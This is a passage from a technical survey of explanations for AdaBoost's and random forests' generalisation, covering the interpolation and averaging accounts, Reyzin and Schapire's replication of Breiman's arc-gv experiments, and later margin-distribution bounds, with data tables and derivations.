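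If every round has an advantage of at least γ, a long enough block always fits the data, but later blocks may need to be longer than the first. The weight of example i at the end of a block equals its starting weight D(i) times $e^{-y_i B_j(x_i)}$, divided by the product of the block's normalising factors $Z_t$. No weight can exceed 1, so the block classifies the example correctly once that product is below D(i), which takes at most about $\ln(1/D(i))/(2\gamma^2)$ rounds. In the first block D(i) = 1/n, which gives the familiar $\ln(n)/(2\gamma^2)$. Later blocks start with very uneven weights, and an example with a tiny weight may need a much longer block. Beja-Battais (2023), in *Overview of AdaBoost*, says only that it is "reasonable to think" that the later blocks interpolate.

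The averaging explanation needs blocks of rounds that fit the training data but disagree with one another away from the training points. In the six-point example, AdaBoost cycles through the same three stumps, so each block of three rounds fits the data perfectly and, in the long run, gives the same weighted vote as the previous block. Averaging these blocks therefore changes nothing.

### The simulations

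The evidence that AdaBoost's blocks do this comes mostly from simulated data, for which Wyner and colleagues knew the best possible rule. Their base classifiers were trees of depth up to eight, which can have up to 256 leaves.

The main experiment was close to Mease and Wyner's pure-noise example. The 5,000 training points had 20 uniform features that carried no information, and 20% of the labels were −, so the best rule always predicts +. AdaBoost disagreed with this rule on 14.3% of new points after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1000, while still fitting all 1,000 minority labels. Each of the ten blocks fitted the training data by itself. A random forest disagreed with the best rule on one new point in 10,000. On test points only 0.1 away from each minority example, the nearest-neighbour rule was always wrong, but AdaBoost's error kept falling even after its error on ordinary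 new points was practically zero.

A constant guess would do best on pure noise, so they also tried problems with a signal. In one, 1,000 points lay in a square, with one label more likely inside a circle and the other more likely outside it. The Bayes error was 10%. AdaBoost and a random forest both had an error of about 13%, compared with 18% for a single pruned tree and 20% for the nearest-neighbour rule.

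Another problem had five features, 400 training points and a Bayes error of 20%. AdaBoost fitted the data within ten rounds, so a run of 100 rounds made ten blocks of ten. Averaged over 200 repetitions, the share of new points on which it departed from the best rule fell from 19% after the first block to 15% after all ten. The authors then measured how strongly the blocks' errors were correlated, since uncorrelated errors cancel best:

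| Method | Trees in each block | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 10 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.81 |
| Bagging | 100 | 0.92 |

They read this as a sign that AdaBoost actively decorrelates its errors, but the comparison is unfair because the block sizes differ. Two votes over 100 bagged trees will agree more than two votes over ten, because each is closer to what bagging converges to. Some of the gap between 0.49 and 0.92 must come from the difference in block size.

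The real-data experiment used 5,404 recorded vowels with five features each, and averaged results over 100 random splits. Every method was also refitted after 100 training labels were flipped.

| Test error on the vowels | Original labels | 100 labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, 1000 rounds | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Random forest | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 10.5% | 12.6% |

In small boxes around two of the flipped points, which they presented as typical, AdaBoost labelled more of each box correctly as the rounds went by, but still reproduced the wrong label at the point itself.

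### What Wyner and his co-authors hold against the rival accounts

Their objections to margins are brief and rely mostly on other people's work. They cite arc-gv and the poor results of other algorithms that maximise the minimum margin, but accept that the whole margin distribution may matter instead, and call the role of margins "still an area of active research".

"Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers" is more critical of the statistical view. It argues that this view cannot cover random forests, which optimise no overall loss, and does not explain why the test error keeps falling after the training error reaches zero. It also cites a 2013 experiment by Robert Freund, Paul Grigas and Rahul Mazumder, in which AdaBoost clearly beat two variants, one that minimised the exponential loss much faster and one that did so much more slowly. Contrary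 to the statisticians' advice, it recommends using large trees, running many rounds, and neither regularising nor stopping early.

The averaging account is less of a rival to margins than the paper suggests. Suppose we divide a boosting run into blocks of rounds, and block j holds a share $w_j$ of the total voting weight. The full vote's margin on an example is then the average of the blocks' margins on it, weighted by the $w_j$. If different blocks find different examples hard, the full vote's minimum margin is larger than the weighted average of the blocks' minimum margins. Averaging varied interpolating classifiers therefore raises small margins. On "letter", five trees already fit the training data, so a run of 1000 rounds can be read as up to 200 short blocks. Under either account, we would expect the minimum margin to rise and the test error to fall, as they do in that run.

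### Whether interpolation does the work

Wyner and his co-authors argue that AdaBoost and random forests work "not in spite, but because of interpolation". This is a conjecture, and they decline to define "spiked-smooth" technically.

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, disputed the interpolation explanation for random forests. They argued that it seems to apply just as well to bagging, so it cannot explain why forests often do better. Forests also don't always interpolate. Each example appears in about 63% of the resamples, and a forest of full-depth trees is sure to label it correctly only if it appears in more than half of them. With 100 trees and 1,000 examples, the chance that every example does is about 1%. It is nearly certain with 500 trees, the number in Wyner's forests, but many users grow fewer and still get good results. Mentch and Zhou also compared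 forests with bagging on regression problems at varying noise levels. The forests' advantage was largest when the noise was high and disappeared when it was low. They took this as evidence against interpolation, because fitting every label should help only when the labels are reliable.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Wyner claimed that averaged interpolating classifiers resist noise, and supported this with simulations in which 10% to 20% of labels disagreed with the best rule. Mentch and Zhou also studied only forests, and their point about resamples does not apply to AdaBoost when it trains every tree on the full, reweighted sample.

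*Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) supplied the missing measurement of how concentrated a prediction is on a few training labels. A tree that predicts the average label in each leaf, or an average of such trees, predicts a weighted average of the training labels. If $s_i(x)$ is the weight on training label i, the measure is $n\sum_i s_i(x)^2$. It equals n for the nearest-neighbour rule and n/k for an average over k neighbours. At a training point, every full-depth tree puts all its weight on that point's own label, so a forest of them scores n. At a new point, two such trees may use the labels of different training examples, in which case their average scores n/2.

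In simulations with 500 training points, forests of full-depth trees were much smoother at new points than at training points, as Wyner and his co-authors had conjectured. Forests that did not interpolate showed a smaller gap of the same kind. Averaging helped in that setting, but interpolation was not necessary. Forests of trees with 100, 200 and 500 leaves had practically the same test error, although only the last fitted the data perfectly.

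Curth and colleagues also measured gradient boosting, a descendant of AdaBoost that fits each new tree to the remaining errors. The gap between training and new points also developed there, at every tree depth. But the predictions became less smooth as trees were added, whereas Wyner argues that later rounds smooth the fit. This is not a direct test of Wyner's claim, which concerns AdaBoost after it has fitted the data, because the runs were regressions with a step size of 0.05.

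Their analysis also helps with "ringnorm". They argue that the usual division into bias and variance misses a third benefit of combining trees, which is that a combination can represent functions no single tree can. A weighted sum of stumps, unlike a single stump, can approximate a sphere.

### Stumps

The account fits deep trees best. In the five-feature simulation, boosted stumps never reached zero training error, so no block of them interpolated. After 250 rounds they disagreed with the best rule on 14.1% of new points, compared with 11.6% for the large trees, and they had been getting worse since about round 25. These figures come from a single run, but the authors report that the pattern recurs and attribute it to stumps being too coarse to isolate a noisy point.

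The averaging view explains why stumps can lose to deep trees on noisy data, but not why boosting stumps often works so well. Boosting stumps removed most of the error on "ringnorm", and stumps beat larger trees in Mease and Wyner's noise-free simulations. On the vowel data, deeper trees had lower test error, yet boosted stumps had hardly overfitted after 1000 rounds. Because the theory depends on averaging interpolating classifiers, it explains little when no part of the run interpolates.

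### Later theory

Theorists have since proved that fitting noisy labels can be harmless, but their results only partly support Wyner's account. *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?* (2022) analyses several kinds of forest. Some can interpolate and still be consistent if the regions spoiled by noise shrink fast enough, which is the condition in the grid count. For forests that use the labels to choose their splits, as practical ones do, the paper suggests without proving that interpolation is harmless, and warns that it may slow convergence.

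Theoretical work on boosting has relied on margins. AdaBoost with small steps approaches the vote with the largest minimum margin, and theorists have studied that vote. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifiers*, proved that when it fits noisy labels in a linear model with p features, its prediction error vanishes, but only at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{\ln(p/n)}$. Leaving out constants, that is 0.38 with a thousand features per example and 0.27 with a million. The error fell much faster in Wyner's 20-feature simulation, though a linear model in very many features is a very different problem from deep trees in a few. *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting...* (2020) derives the exact limit of the error when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. The derivation uses the largest achievable margin, not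 averaging over blocks.

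## Whether Breiman's comparison was fair

Breiman's case against margins depends on the trees used by arc-gv and AdaBoost being equally complex, which he tried to ensure by giving every tree the same number of leaves. In 2006 Reyzin and Schapire repeated his experiments and argued that this was not enough, because arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's and more prone to overfitting. Schapire had a stake in the outcome because he had helped develop the margin explanation, but he and Reyzin confirmed Breiman's main finding before disputing the conclusion he drew from it.

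### The replication

Reyzin and Schapire followed Breiman's procedure. In each round, CART grew a full tree on the weighted examples and then pruned it to the 16-leaf subtree with the lowest weighted error. They chose 16 leaves because Breiman's case was most convincing at that size. According to *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019), arc-gv had given larger margins than AdaBoost on 98% of his training data. Breiman had stopped after 100 rounds, but in the new runs arc-gv's margins were not clearly larger until round 500, so Reyzin and Schapire used 500 rounds to test his objection in its strongest form.

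Three of the five datasets were breast cancer, ionosphere (radar signals) and splice (DNA sequences). The other two were handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 1 from 7 ("ocr17") or 4 from 9 ("ocr49"). The results are averages over ten random splits into training and test data.

| Dataset | Test examples per split | Test error: AdaBoost | Test error: arc-gv | Minimum margin: AdaBoost | Minimum margin: arc-gv |
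|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 69 | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Ionosphere | 36 | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| ocr17 | 5,000 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ocr49 | 5,000 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Splice | 2,175 | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Arc-gv had a larger minimum margin and a higher test error than AdaBoost on all five datasets. On breast cancer its whole margin distribution was better, and Reyzin and Schapire described the breast cancer graph as representative of the others. They gave no standard errors, and some of the differences rest on few mistakes. On breast cancer, arc-gv made 21 mistakes over all ten splits and AdaBoost made 17. The ocr17 result is more solid, since arc-gv made about 88 mistakes per split and AdaBoost made about 48.

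### Deeper trees

A tree's depth is the largest number of tests any example passes through. A tree with 16 leaves has a depth of 4 if it is perfectly balanced and 15 if it splits off one leaf at a time. A leaf at the end of a long chain of tests can single out a handful of examples, so deep trees can fit chance patterns in the sample more easily. In 2002, Llew Mason, Bartlett and Mostefa Golea had already suggested depth as a measure of a tree's complexity.

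In the breast cancer runs, the average depth of AdaBoost's trees gradually fell as boosting went on, while that of arc-gv's trees rose for about 200 rounds and then levelled off at a higher value. A likely reason is that arc-gv concentrates weight on the few examples with the smallest margins, and isolating a few examples takes a series of tests, though Reyzin and Schapire did not investigate this.

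They also measured how much the individual trees overfitted by averaging the trees' training and test errors over the whole run, with every example weighted equally.

| Dataset | Tree depth: AdaBoost, arc-gv | Test error of a single tree: AdaBoost, arc-gv | Test error minus training error: AdaBoost, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 7.86, 9.71 | 13.2%, 10.4% | 3.5, 4.1 points |
| Ionosphere | 7.23, 8.89 | 19.8%, 12.5% | 8.9, 9.9 |
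| ocr17 | 7.41, 7.47 | 5.6%, 2.6% | 1.9, 2.0 |
| ocr49 | 6.70, 7.39 | 24.8%, 21.9% | 3.7, 4.1 |
| Splice | 6.67, 7.12 | 27.7%, 23.9% | 4.3, 4.7 |

Arc-gv's trees were deeper and had the larger gap on every dataset. Reyzin and Schapire connected this to the 1998 bound by counting trees. The VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, and limiting depth makes the class smaller. A 16-leaf tree can have about 9.7 million shapes, of which 3.4 million have a depth of at most 8. If arc-gv draws on a larger class of trees than AdaBoost, other factors are no longer equal, and arc-gv's higher error does not contradict the margin explanation.

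### How much depth can explain

Tree depth can explain very little of the difference in error on ocr17. The average depths were 7.47 and 7.41 and the gaps 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv's error was nearly double AdaBoost's. On breast cancer, where the depths differed most, arc-gv's error was only about a quarter higher. Five datasets are too few to rule out a general relation between depth and error, but ocr17 shows that something other than depth can produce a large difference in error.

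Depth also affects the 1998 bound much less than the argument needs. On ocr49 each image has 196 pixels with four possible intensities, so each of a tree's 15 tests picks one of 196 × 3 = 588 questions. Together the tests contribute 15 ln 588 ≈ 96 to ln |H|, and the 16 leaf labels contribute another 11. The shape of the tree contributes 14 if the depth is at most 7 and 16 if there is no limit. Removing the limit raises ln |H| from about 121 to 123 and the complexity term by less than 1%. Arc-gv's minimum margin was 8% larger than AdaBoost's, and the complexity term falls in proportion as θ rises. By this count the bound is still lower for arc-gv on ocr49, so the depth argument has to rely on the general idea that deep trees overfit, which is plausible but which Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee did not prove.

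The figures for single trees also suggest a different explanation. Although arc-gv's trees had the larger gaps, they were more accurate on new data than AdaBoost's on every dataset. Arc-gv lost this advantage when the trees voted. On ocr17, voting reduced AdaBoost's error from 5.6% for the average tree to 0.96%, but arc-gv's only from 2.6% to 1.76%. Voting helps little when the trees misclassify the same examples, so arc-gv's trees probably shared more of their mistakes. The averaging view would lead one to look for this difference. Reyzin and Schapire noted that better trees need not make a better vote, but they did not measure how much the trees' errors overlapped.

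### The same comparison with stumps

Reyzin and Schapire turned to decision stumps, which all have the same shape, to control complexity properly. They wrote that the margin theory would be in serious doubt if arc-gv again had better margins and higher error. They ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials.

| Dataset | Test error: AdaBoost, arc-gv | Minimum margin: AdaBoost, arc-gv | Average margin: AdaBoost, arc-gv |
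|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29%, 4.15% | −0.06, −0.01 | 0.27, 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58%, 10.27% | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.09 |
| ocr17 | 1.10%, 1.12% | 0.06, 0.03 | 0.36, 0.14 |
| ocr49 | 6.28%, 6.38% | −0.07, −0.02 | 0.20, 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79%, 7.22% | −0.07, −0.01 | 0.21, 0.06 |

Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five datasets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on all five. Reyzin and Schapire concluded that when arc-gv could not use more complex trees, it increased the minimum margin by leaving most examples with smaller margins. The 1998 bound depends on the whole margin distribution, so it no longer favours arc-gv, and AdaBoost did have the lower error on four of the five datasets.

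The difference in average margin comes mostly from the voting weights. Averaged over the training examples, the margin of a vote equals

$$\sum_t a_t\,(1-2e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the fraction of training examples that stump t gets wrong. On breast cancer the average stump got 40.5% wrong in AdaBoost's run and 41.7% in arc-gv's, so equal votes would have given average margins of 0.19 and 0.17. The actual values were 0.27 and 0.07. AdaBoost must therefore have given more weight to the stumps that did best on the original sample, and arc-gv to those that did worst. The other four datasets show the same pattern. The two algorithms found stumps of similar quality and used them differently.

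The experiment is weak support for the margin explanation. AdaBoost had much larger average margins than arc-gv, but its error was only 0.02 to 0.69 percentage points lower, except on breast cancer, where its average margin was almost four times arc-gv's and its error was slightly higher. Most of the minimum margins are negative, so the vote still misclassified some training examples and the runs stopped well before arc-gv could reach the largest minimum margin. Reyzin and Schapire note in a footnote that with more rounds the two margin distributions begin to converge, and so do the test errors. That agrees with the margin explanation, but the contrast in the table then depends on stopping early. *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms* (2008) compared the two algorithms with stumps on ten datasets. After 500 rounds, AdaBoost still had the lower error on eight of them, though never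 by more than one percentage point.

The stump results led Reyzin and Schapire to suggest that an algorithm designed to maximise the average or median margin might beat both AdaBoost and arc-gv. The evidence is mixed. In *Boosting Revisited*, Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods on 20 datasets, using at most 100 trees per ensemble. With stumps, a method that maximises the sum of the margins, with extra weight on the negative ones, averaged 80.8% accuracy, against 79.9% for AdaBoost. Another, which maximises the margins' average and minimises their variance, came last with 78.5%.

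### What the reply answers

Breiman's result had challenged the claim that larger margins mean fewer mistakes when other things are equal, not the 1998 theorem. Reyzin and Schapire showed that other things were not equal in his trees, and later authors accepted this. *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms* calls the original comparison unfair, and Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, state that comparing margins is meaningful only when the base classifiers are equally complex.

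The 2008 paper also identifies two gaps in the reply. First, the reply does not address Breiman's sharper minimum-margin bound. In the stump experiment, arc-gv usually had the larger minimum margin and the higher error, so the argument from that bound stood until somebody proved a still sharper bound in terms of the whole margin distribution. Second, the reply leaves unclear what makes a distribution "better". Reyzin and Schapire compared average margins, which do not appear in the 1998 bound, so a larger average does not by itself imply a better guarantee. The reply also does not refute the LP-AdaBoost results, since the votes compared there shared the same base classifiers.

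Neither of the 2006 experiments shows that larger margins cause lower error. With 16-leaf trees, the algorithm with larger margins did worse, but the depth argument is a reason to disregard that result. With stumps, the algorithm with larger average margins usually did slightly better, but its voting weights also differed in ways that could affect the error other than through the margins. A direct test would have to improve the whole margin distribution without changing the complexity of the base classifiers, and check whether the error falls.

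### The test they proposed

Reyzin and Schapire ended by asking whether there is a class of base classifiers of constant complexity on which arc-gv has the better margin distribution overall. If there is, the margin explanation predicts that arc-gv will also have the lower error on it. They had tried base classifiers other than stumps, and AdaBoost had the higher average margin every time. They suspected that arc-gv might be unable to get a better distribution unless it "cheats" by using more complex base classifiers.

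Nobody appears to have run this test with arc-gv since. *Layered Logic Classifiers* (Tu, Dollar and Wu, 2014) lists arc-gv's results on four of the same datasets, as ratios of error with CART trees to error with stumps. Almost all of these match the ratios of the 2006 numbers, so they seem to be recalculated from those numbers rather than taken from a new experiment.

The closest thing to the proposed test changes the weights instead of the algorithm. Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, ran AdaBoost, recorded the margin $m_i$ of each training example, and then used linear programming to find new voting weights for the same trees:

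$$\text{maximise } \xi \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\sum_t a_t h_t(x_i)\ge m_i+\xi \ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \xi\ge 0,\quad a_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_t a_t=1.$$

No margin can fall here, unlike in LP-AdaBoost, so the margin distribution is at least as good as before and the 1998 bound is no worse.

In one example, Martinez and Gray used 500 trees with 16 leaves and a depth of 4 on a dataset of credit applications. Such trees all have the same shape, which removes the difference that Reyzin and Schapire had found in Breiman's comparison. The new weights raised every margin by at least 0.03, but the test error rose from 11.1% to 14.4%, or from about 23 mistakes to 30. On the ionosphere dataset, with 750 four-leaf trees, the margins rose by a similar amount and the error fell from 6.6% to 5.7%, a difference of one test example.

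The main study covered 20 datasets. With stumps, the linear program could rarely improve on AdaBoost's margins, so the many ties are not evidence for or against the theory. With four-leaf trees of depth 2, at four run lengths from 250 to 1000 rounds, Martinez and Gray found that the linear program's weights had the lower test error in 12 cases and AdaBoost's in 10, with 58 ties. Many of these ties also came from runs in which the margins barely changed.

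A fairer reading counts only the 27 comparisons in which the average margin rose by 0.03 or more. The error fell in nine of these, rose in six and stayed the same in twelve. Four of the twelve ties are on a dataset where AdaBoost already had no test errors. The 27 comparisons come from only eight datasets, and several have around 60 test examples, so one or two mistakes decide the result. The clearest case is "twonorm", one of Breiman's artificial problems with 3,000 test examples, where the new weights raised the error by 0.6 to 0.9 points at all four run lengths, although no training margin had fallen.

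These results give little support to the prediction that better margins bring lower error at constant complexity. The linear program also gives most trees a weight of zero, unlike AdaBoost, and the margin bounds ignore this difference. In the credit example it kept 94 of the 500 trees. If part of boosting's success comes from averaging many different trees, discarding four fifths of them could reduce accuracy and offset any gain from the larger margins. Martinez and Gray did not separate the two effects. They presented their findings as evidence that raising all the margins is not enough to lower the error, and did not claim to have disproved the margin explanation.

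## Whether the whole margin distribution matters more than the smallest margin

Reyzin and Schapire's reply did not address Breiman's sharper minimum-margin bound, so anyone who trusted that bound still had a reason to expect arc-gv to do better than AdaBoost. To remove that reason, defenders of the margin explanation needed a bound that uses the whole margin distribution and is never worse than Breiman's.

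Sharper bounds on the whole distribution already existed, but nobody could compare them with Breiman's. In *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* (2002), Koltchinskii and Panchenko used Rademacher complexity instead of polls and removed the logarithmic factors from the 1998 complexity term. They also proved a faster rate for votes with no training errors. For base classifiers of VC dimension 2 and a minimum margin of θ, their bound is of order $(1/(n\theta))^{2/3}$, compared with $(1/(n\theta^2))^{1/2}$ in 1998. With n = 10,000 and θ = 1/2, that is 0.003 against 0.02, leaving out constants and logarithms. The comparison with Breiman's bound fails because the proof shows that a constant exists but does not give its value. In experiments with AdaBoost and simple base classifiers such as stumps, a constant of 1 worked rather well, and the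 bounds held even at faster rates than the theory allows, possibly because AdaBoost reaches only a small part of the space of possible votes. Their 2005 paper, *Complexities of convex combinations and bounding the generalization error in classification*, therefore proved bounds that also depend on the individual vote. These are lower when a few base classifiers hold most of the voting weight, or when many of the base classifiers are nearly alike.

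### The equilibrium margin

Wang and colleagues published a bound with explicit constants in 2011, after a first version in 2008. Their proof uses random polls, as the 1998 proof did. The 1998 proof limits the difference between how often a poll has a small margin on new examples and how often it has one on the training examples. Wang and colleagues instead worked with the two frequencies themselves, because a given difference is much less likely to arise by chance when both are small.

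The calculation is the same as for a biased coin. If an event has probability p, the chance that it happens at most qn times in n independent trials, for a q below p, is at most $e^{-nD(q\|p)}$, where

$$D(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This quantity is zero at p = q and grows as p moves above q. Now suppose we have seen the event with frequency q and are willing to rule out any p that makes such a low frequency less likely than $e^{-nu}$. The largest p that remains is the one above q with $D(q\|p) = u$. Call it $D^{-1}(q,u)$. For u = 0.01 it takes these values:

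| Observed frequency q | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest remaining probability | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.570 |
| Excess over q | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.070 |

The excess is about u at q = 0, the kind of term in Breiman's bound, and about $\sqrt{u/2}$ at q = 1/2, the kind in the 1998 bound. It changes continuously between the two, so a few examples with small margins should raise the bound only a little.

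For each fraction q, let $\theta_q$ be the highest margin level such that at most a fraction q of the training examples have margins at or below it. The theorem for a finite H is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every voting classifier satisfies

$$\text{generalisation error} \;\le\; \frac{\ln|H|}{n} + \min_q D^{-1}\big(q,\,u(\theta_q)\big),$$

$$u(\theta) = \frac1n\left(\frac{8}{\theta^2}\ln\frac{2n^2}{\ln|H|}\,\ln(2|H|) + 2\ln|H| + \ln\frac{n}{\delta}\right).$$

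A larger q lets more training examples have margins below $\theta_q$, so $\theta_q$ can be larger, which makes u smaller. Wang and colleagues call the margin level at the best q the equilibrium margin, and the fraction of training examples below it the equilibrium margin error. Their bound requires only that some training example has a margin above $\sqrt{8/|H|}$, while Breiman's requires every training example to have a margin above twice that level.

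The new bound takes the minimum over all q, including q = 0, where $\theta_0$ is the smallest margin. It is therefore at most $u(\theta_0)$ plus a small term, which has the form of Breiman's bound with 16 instead of 32 in the leading term. Wang and colleagues proved that the new bound is lower than Breiman's whenever the smallest margin is positive and his theorem applies. Replacing $D^{-1}(q,u)$ with the larger quantity $q+\sqrt{u/2}$ gives a bound of the 1998 form. A new consequence is that the fast rate still holds when some examples have margins below θ, as long as their share is no more than about $\ln n\,\ln|H|/(n\theta^2)$.

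The theorem comes with a rule for comparing two votes over the same H. If one vote's equilibrium margin is at least as large as the other's and its equilibrium margin error is no larger, its bound is no higher. The rule does not apply when one vote has both a larger equilibrium margin and a larger equilibrium margin error.

Wang and colleagues also showed that, as n grows, an algorithm that picks the vote with the lowest equilibrium margin bound approaches the smallest error that any vote over H can achieve. The same is true of an algorithm that minimises the 1998 bound. They knew of no such result for the minimum-margin bound when no vote can classify all the training data correctly.

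### A variance-sensitive inequality

*On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (Gao and Zhou, 2010; final version 2013) revisits the same question and ends with a simpler formula. It begins with the k-th margin, the k-th smallest margin in the training set, and for each k proves a bound that is nearly the one above with q fixed at (k − 1)/n. With k = 1 it is a minimum-margin bound much like Breiman's, and the best choice of k gives a result similar to the equilibrium margin bound. If k stays fixed while n grows, the rate is the same for every k, so with enough data, using the third-smallest margin instead of the smallest makes no essential difference.

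Their main theorem rests on a different inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, on which the 1998 proof depends, allows the same gap between an observed frequency and the true probability p whatever p is. But rare events fluctuate less. In 10,000 trials, the observed frequency of an event with p = 1/2 is typically off by about 0.5 percentage points, and that of an event with p = 0.001 by about 0.03 points. Bernstein's inequality makes use of this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability exceeds the observed frequency by at most

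$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}, \qquad V = p(1-p).$$

When p is close to zero, so is the variance V, so the square-root term nearly vanishes and the remaining term falls like 1/n.

Since nobody knows p, and hence V, in advance, Gao and Zhou used a version that estimates the variance from the sample, at the cost of a larger second term, $7\ln(2/\delta)/(3n)$. They then applied it to the polls. There are up to $|H|^N$ polls of size N, so each gets only a tiny share of the allowed failure probability, and the logarithm grows to about $N\ln(2|H|)$. With N of about $8\ln n/\theta^2$ this gives

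$$\mu = \frac{8}{\theta^2}\ln n\,\ln(2|H|) + \ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

The event in question is that the poll has a small margin. Its estimated variance on the training set is at most 1.5 times its frequency there, and that frequency is close to $P_\theta$, the fraction of training examples on which the full vote has a margin below θ. The theorem, for n of at least 5, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every voting classifier satisfies

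$$\text{generalisation error} \;\le\; \frac2n + \min_{\theta}\left[P_\theta + \sqrt{\frac{3\mu}{n}P_\theta} + \frac{7\mu+3\sqrt{3\mu}}{3n}\right].$$

If we write c for $\ln n\,\ln|H|/(n\theta^2)$ and leave out constants and smaller terms, the bracket is $P_\theta + \sqrt{P_\theta\,c} + c$. If θ is the minimum margin, $P_\theta = 0$ and only c remains, which is Breiman's bound. For any other θ, $P_\theta$ is at most 1, so the square root is at most $\sqrt c$. Since c is less than $\sqrt c$ whenever the bound is useful, the bracket is at most $P_\theta$ plus a multiple of $\sqrt c$, which is the 1998 bound.

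The single mislabelled email that raised Breiman's leading term from 0.05 to 127 barely affects this bound, whose three terms still add up to 0.05 at θ = 1/2.

Later authors usually call this theorem the k-th margin bound, although Gao and Zhou gave that name to another theorem in the same paper. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) proved in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* that no bound of this form can be much lower. They prefer it to the equilibrium margin bound, which they find harder to interpret and compute. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) improved the k-th margin bound for finite H. In *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025) gave the first improvement for classes with a finite VC dimension.

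### Two classifiers compared

Suppose there are n = 1,000,000 training examples and |H| = 10,000 base classifiers, and δ = 0.01. Classifier A gives every training example a margin of exactly 0.1. Classifier B gives 1,000 examples (0.1%) a margin of 0.01 and the rest a margin of at least 0.4. A's minimum margin is ten times B's, so A is better by that measure.

For A, Gao and Zhou's bound is lowest at θ = 0.1. No example has a margin below 0.1, so $P_\theta = 0$, and μ is about 109,500. The last term is then $7\mu/(3n) \approx 0.255$, and the full bound is 0.26.

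For B, the minimum margin gives a useless bound, since θ = 0.01 makes μ about 11 million and the bound far greater than 1. At θ = 0.4, μ is only about 6,860 and the bound is about 0.022. This is the sum of 0.001 for the examples with margins below 0.4, 0.0045 for the square root and 0.016 for the last term.

| Proved limit on the error | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 bound, with the constants from its proof | 0.15 | 0.04 |
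| Breiman's minimum-margin bound (1999) | 0.60 | does not apply |
| Equilibrium margin bound (2011) | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Gao and Zhou's main theorem (2013) | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Breiman's theorem requires a minimum margin above $4\sqrt{2/|H|}$, or 0.057 here, so it gives no guarantee for B. The other three bounds give B by far the lower limit.

Gao and Zhou proved that their bound is lower than Breiman's, constants included, under conditions that are mild in practice. Their claim to improve on the 1998 bound concerns only the rate. In the table, the 1998 bound is lower for classifier A because the new proof has larger constants. When no training example has a small margin, the new bound is lower than the old one only once the old complexity term is below about 0.1. The 1998 theorem was also enough to rank B ahead of A, but it could not match Breiman's rate when every margin is large, which was the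 gap Breiman's argument had used.

### The experiments of 2011

Wang and colleagues tested whether their comparison rule picks the better of two votes. They ran AdaBoost for 100 rounds on 17 standard datasets, then used LP-AdaBoost to reweight the same base classifiers. To make H finite, they allowed 100 cut-offs per feature. With 16 features, this gives 2 × 100 × 16 = 3,200 stumps and at most $3{,}200^7$ eight-leaf trees of depth 3, since each such tree has seven tests. They averaged their results over ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation.

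They counted a dataset as agreeing with the theory if the vote the rule selected had a significantly lower test error, or if the two votes tied on all three measures.

| Base classifiers | Datasets | Theory's ranking held on |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 12 large (2,000 to 58,000 examples) | 11 |
| Stumps | 5 small (569 to 1,000 examples) | 4 |
| Eight-leaf trees | 12 large | 8 |
| Eight-leaf trees | 5 small | 1 |

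On "letter" with stumps, for example, LP-AdaBoost raised the minimum margin from −0.31 to zero but lowered the equilibrium margin from 0.20 to zero, and the test error rose from 19.0% to 20.2%. The vote with the larger equilibrium margin, which measures the whole distribution, had the lower test error despite its smaller minimum margin, as the theory predicts.

Most of these successes are weak evidence, however. With stumps, AdaBoost had the lower average test error on ten of the twelve large datasets, so always predicting that AdaBoost would win would have done almost as well as the rule. LP-AdaBoost was also a poor comparison on these datasets. On seven of them, the largest minimum margin it could reach was zero when rounded to three decimals, so essentially no weighting of the stumps could classify all the training data correctly. With trees, the two algorithms had the same test error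 to three decimals in three of the eight successes on large datasets.

The informative cases are the very few in which the rule predicted a higher test error for AdaBoost. On "image" with stumps, LP-AdaBoost had the larger equilibrium margin and the smaller error at it, and its test error was lower, as predicted, at 2.9% against 3.2%. On "wdbc", a small dataset, LP-AdaBoost with trees was again better on both measures, but its test error was higher, at 3.0% against AdaBoost's 2.8%. Wang and colleagues reported another result contrary to the rule, with trees on "breast", which is also a small dataset.

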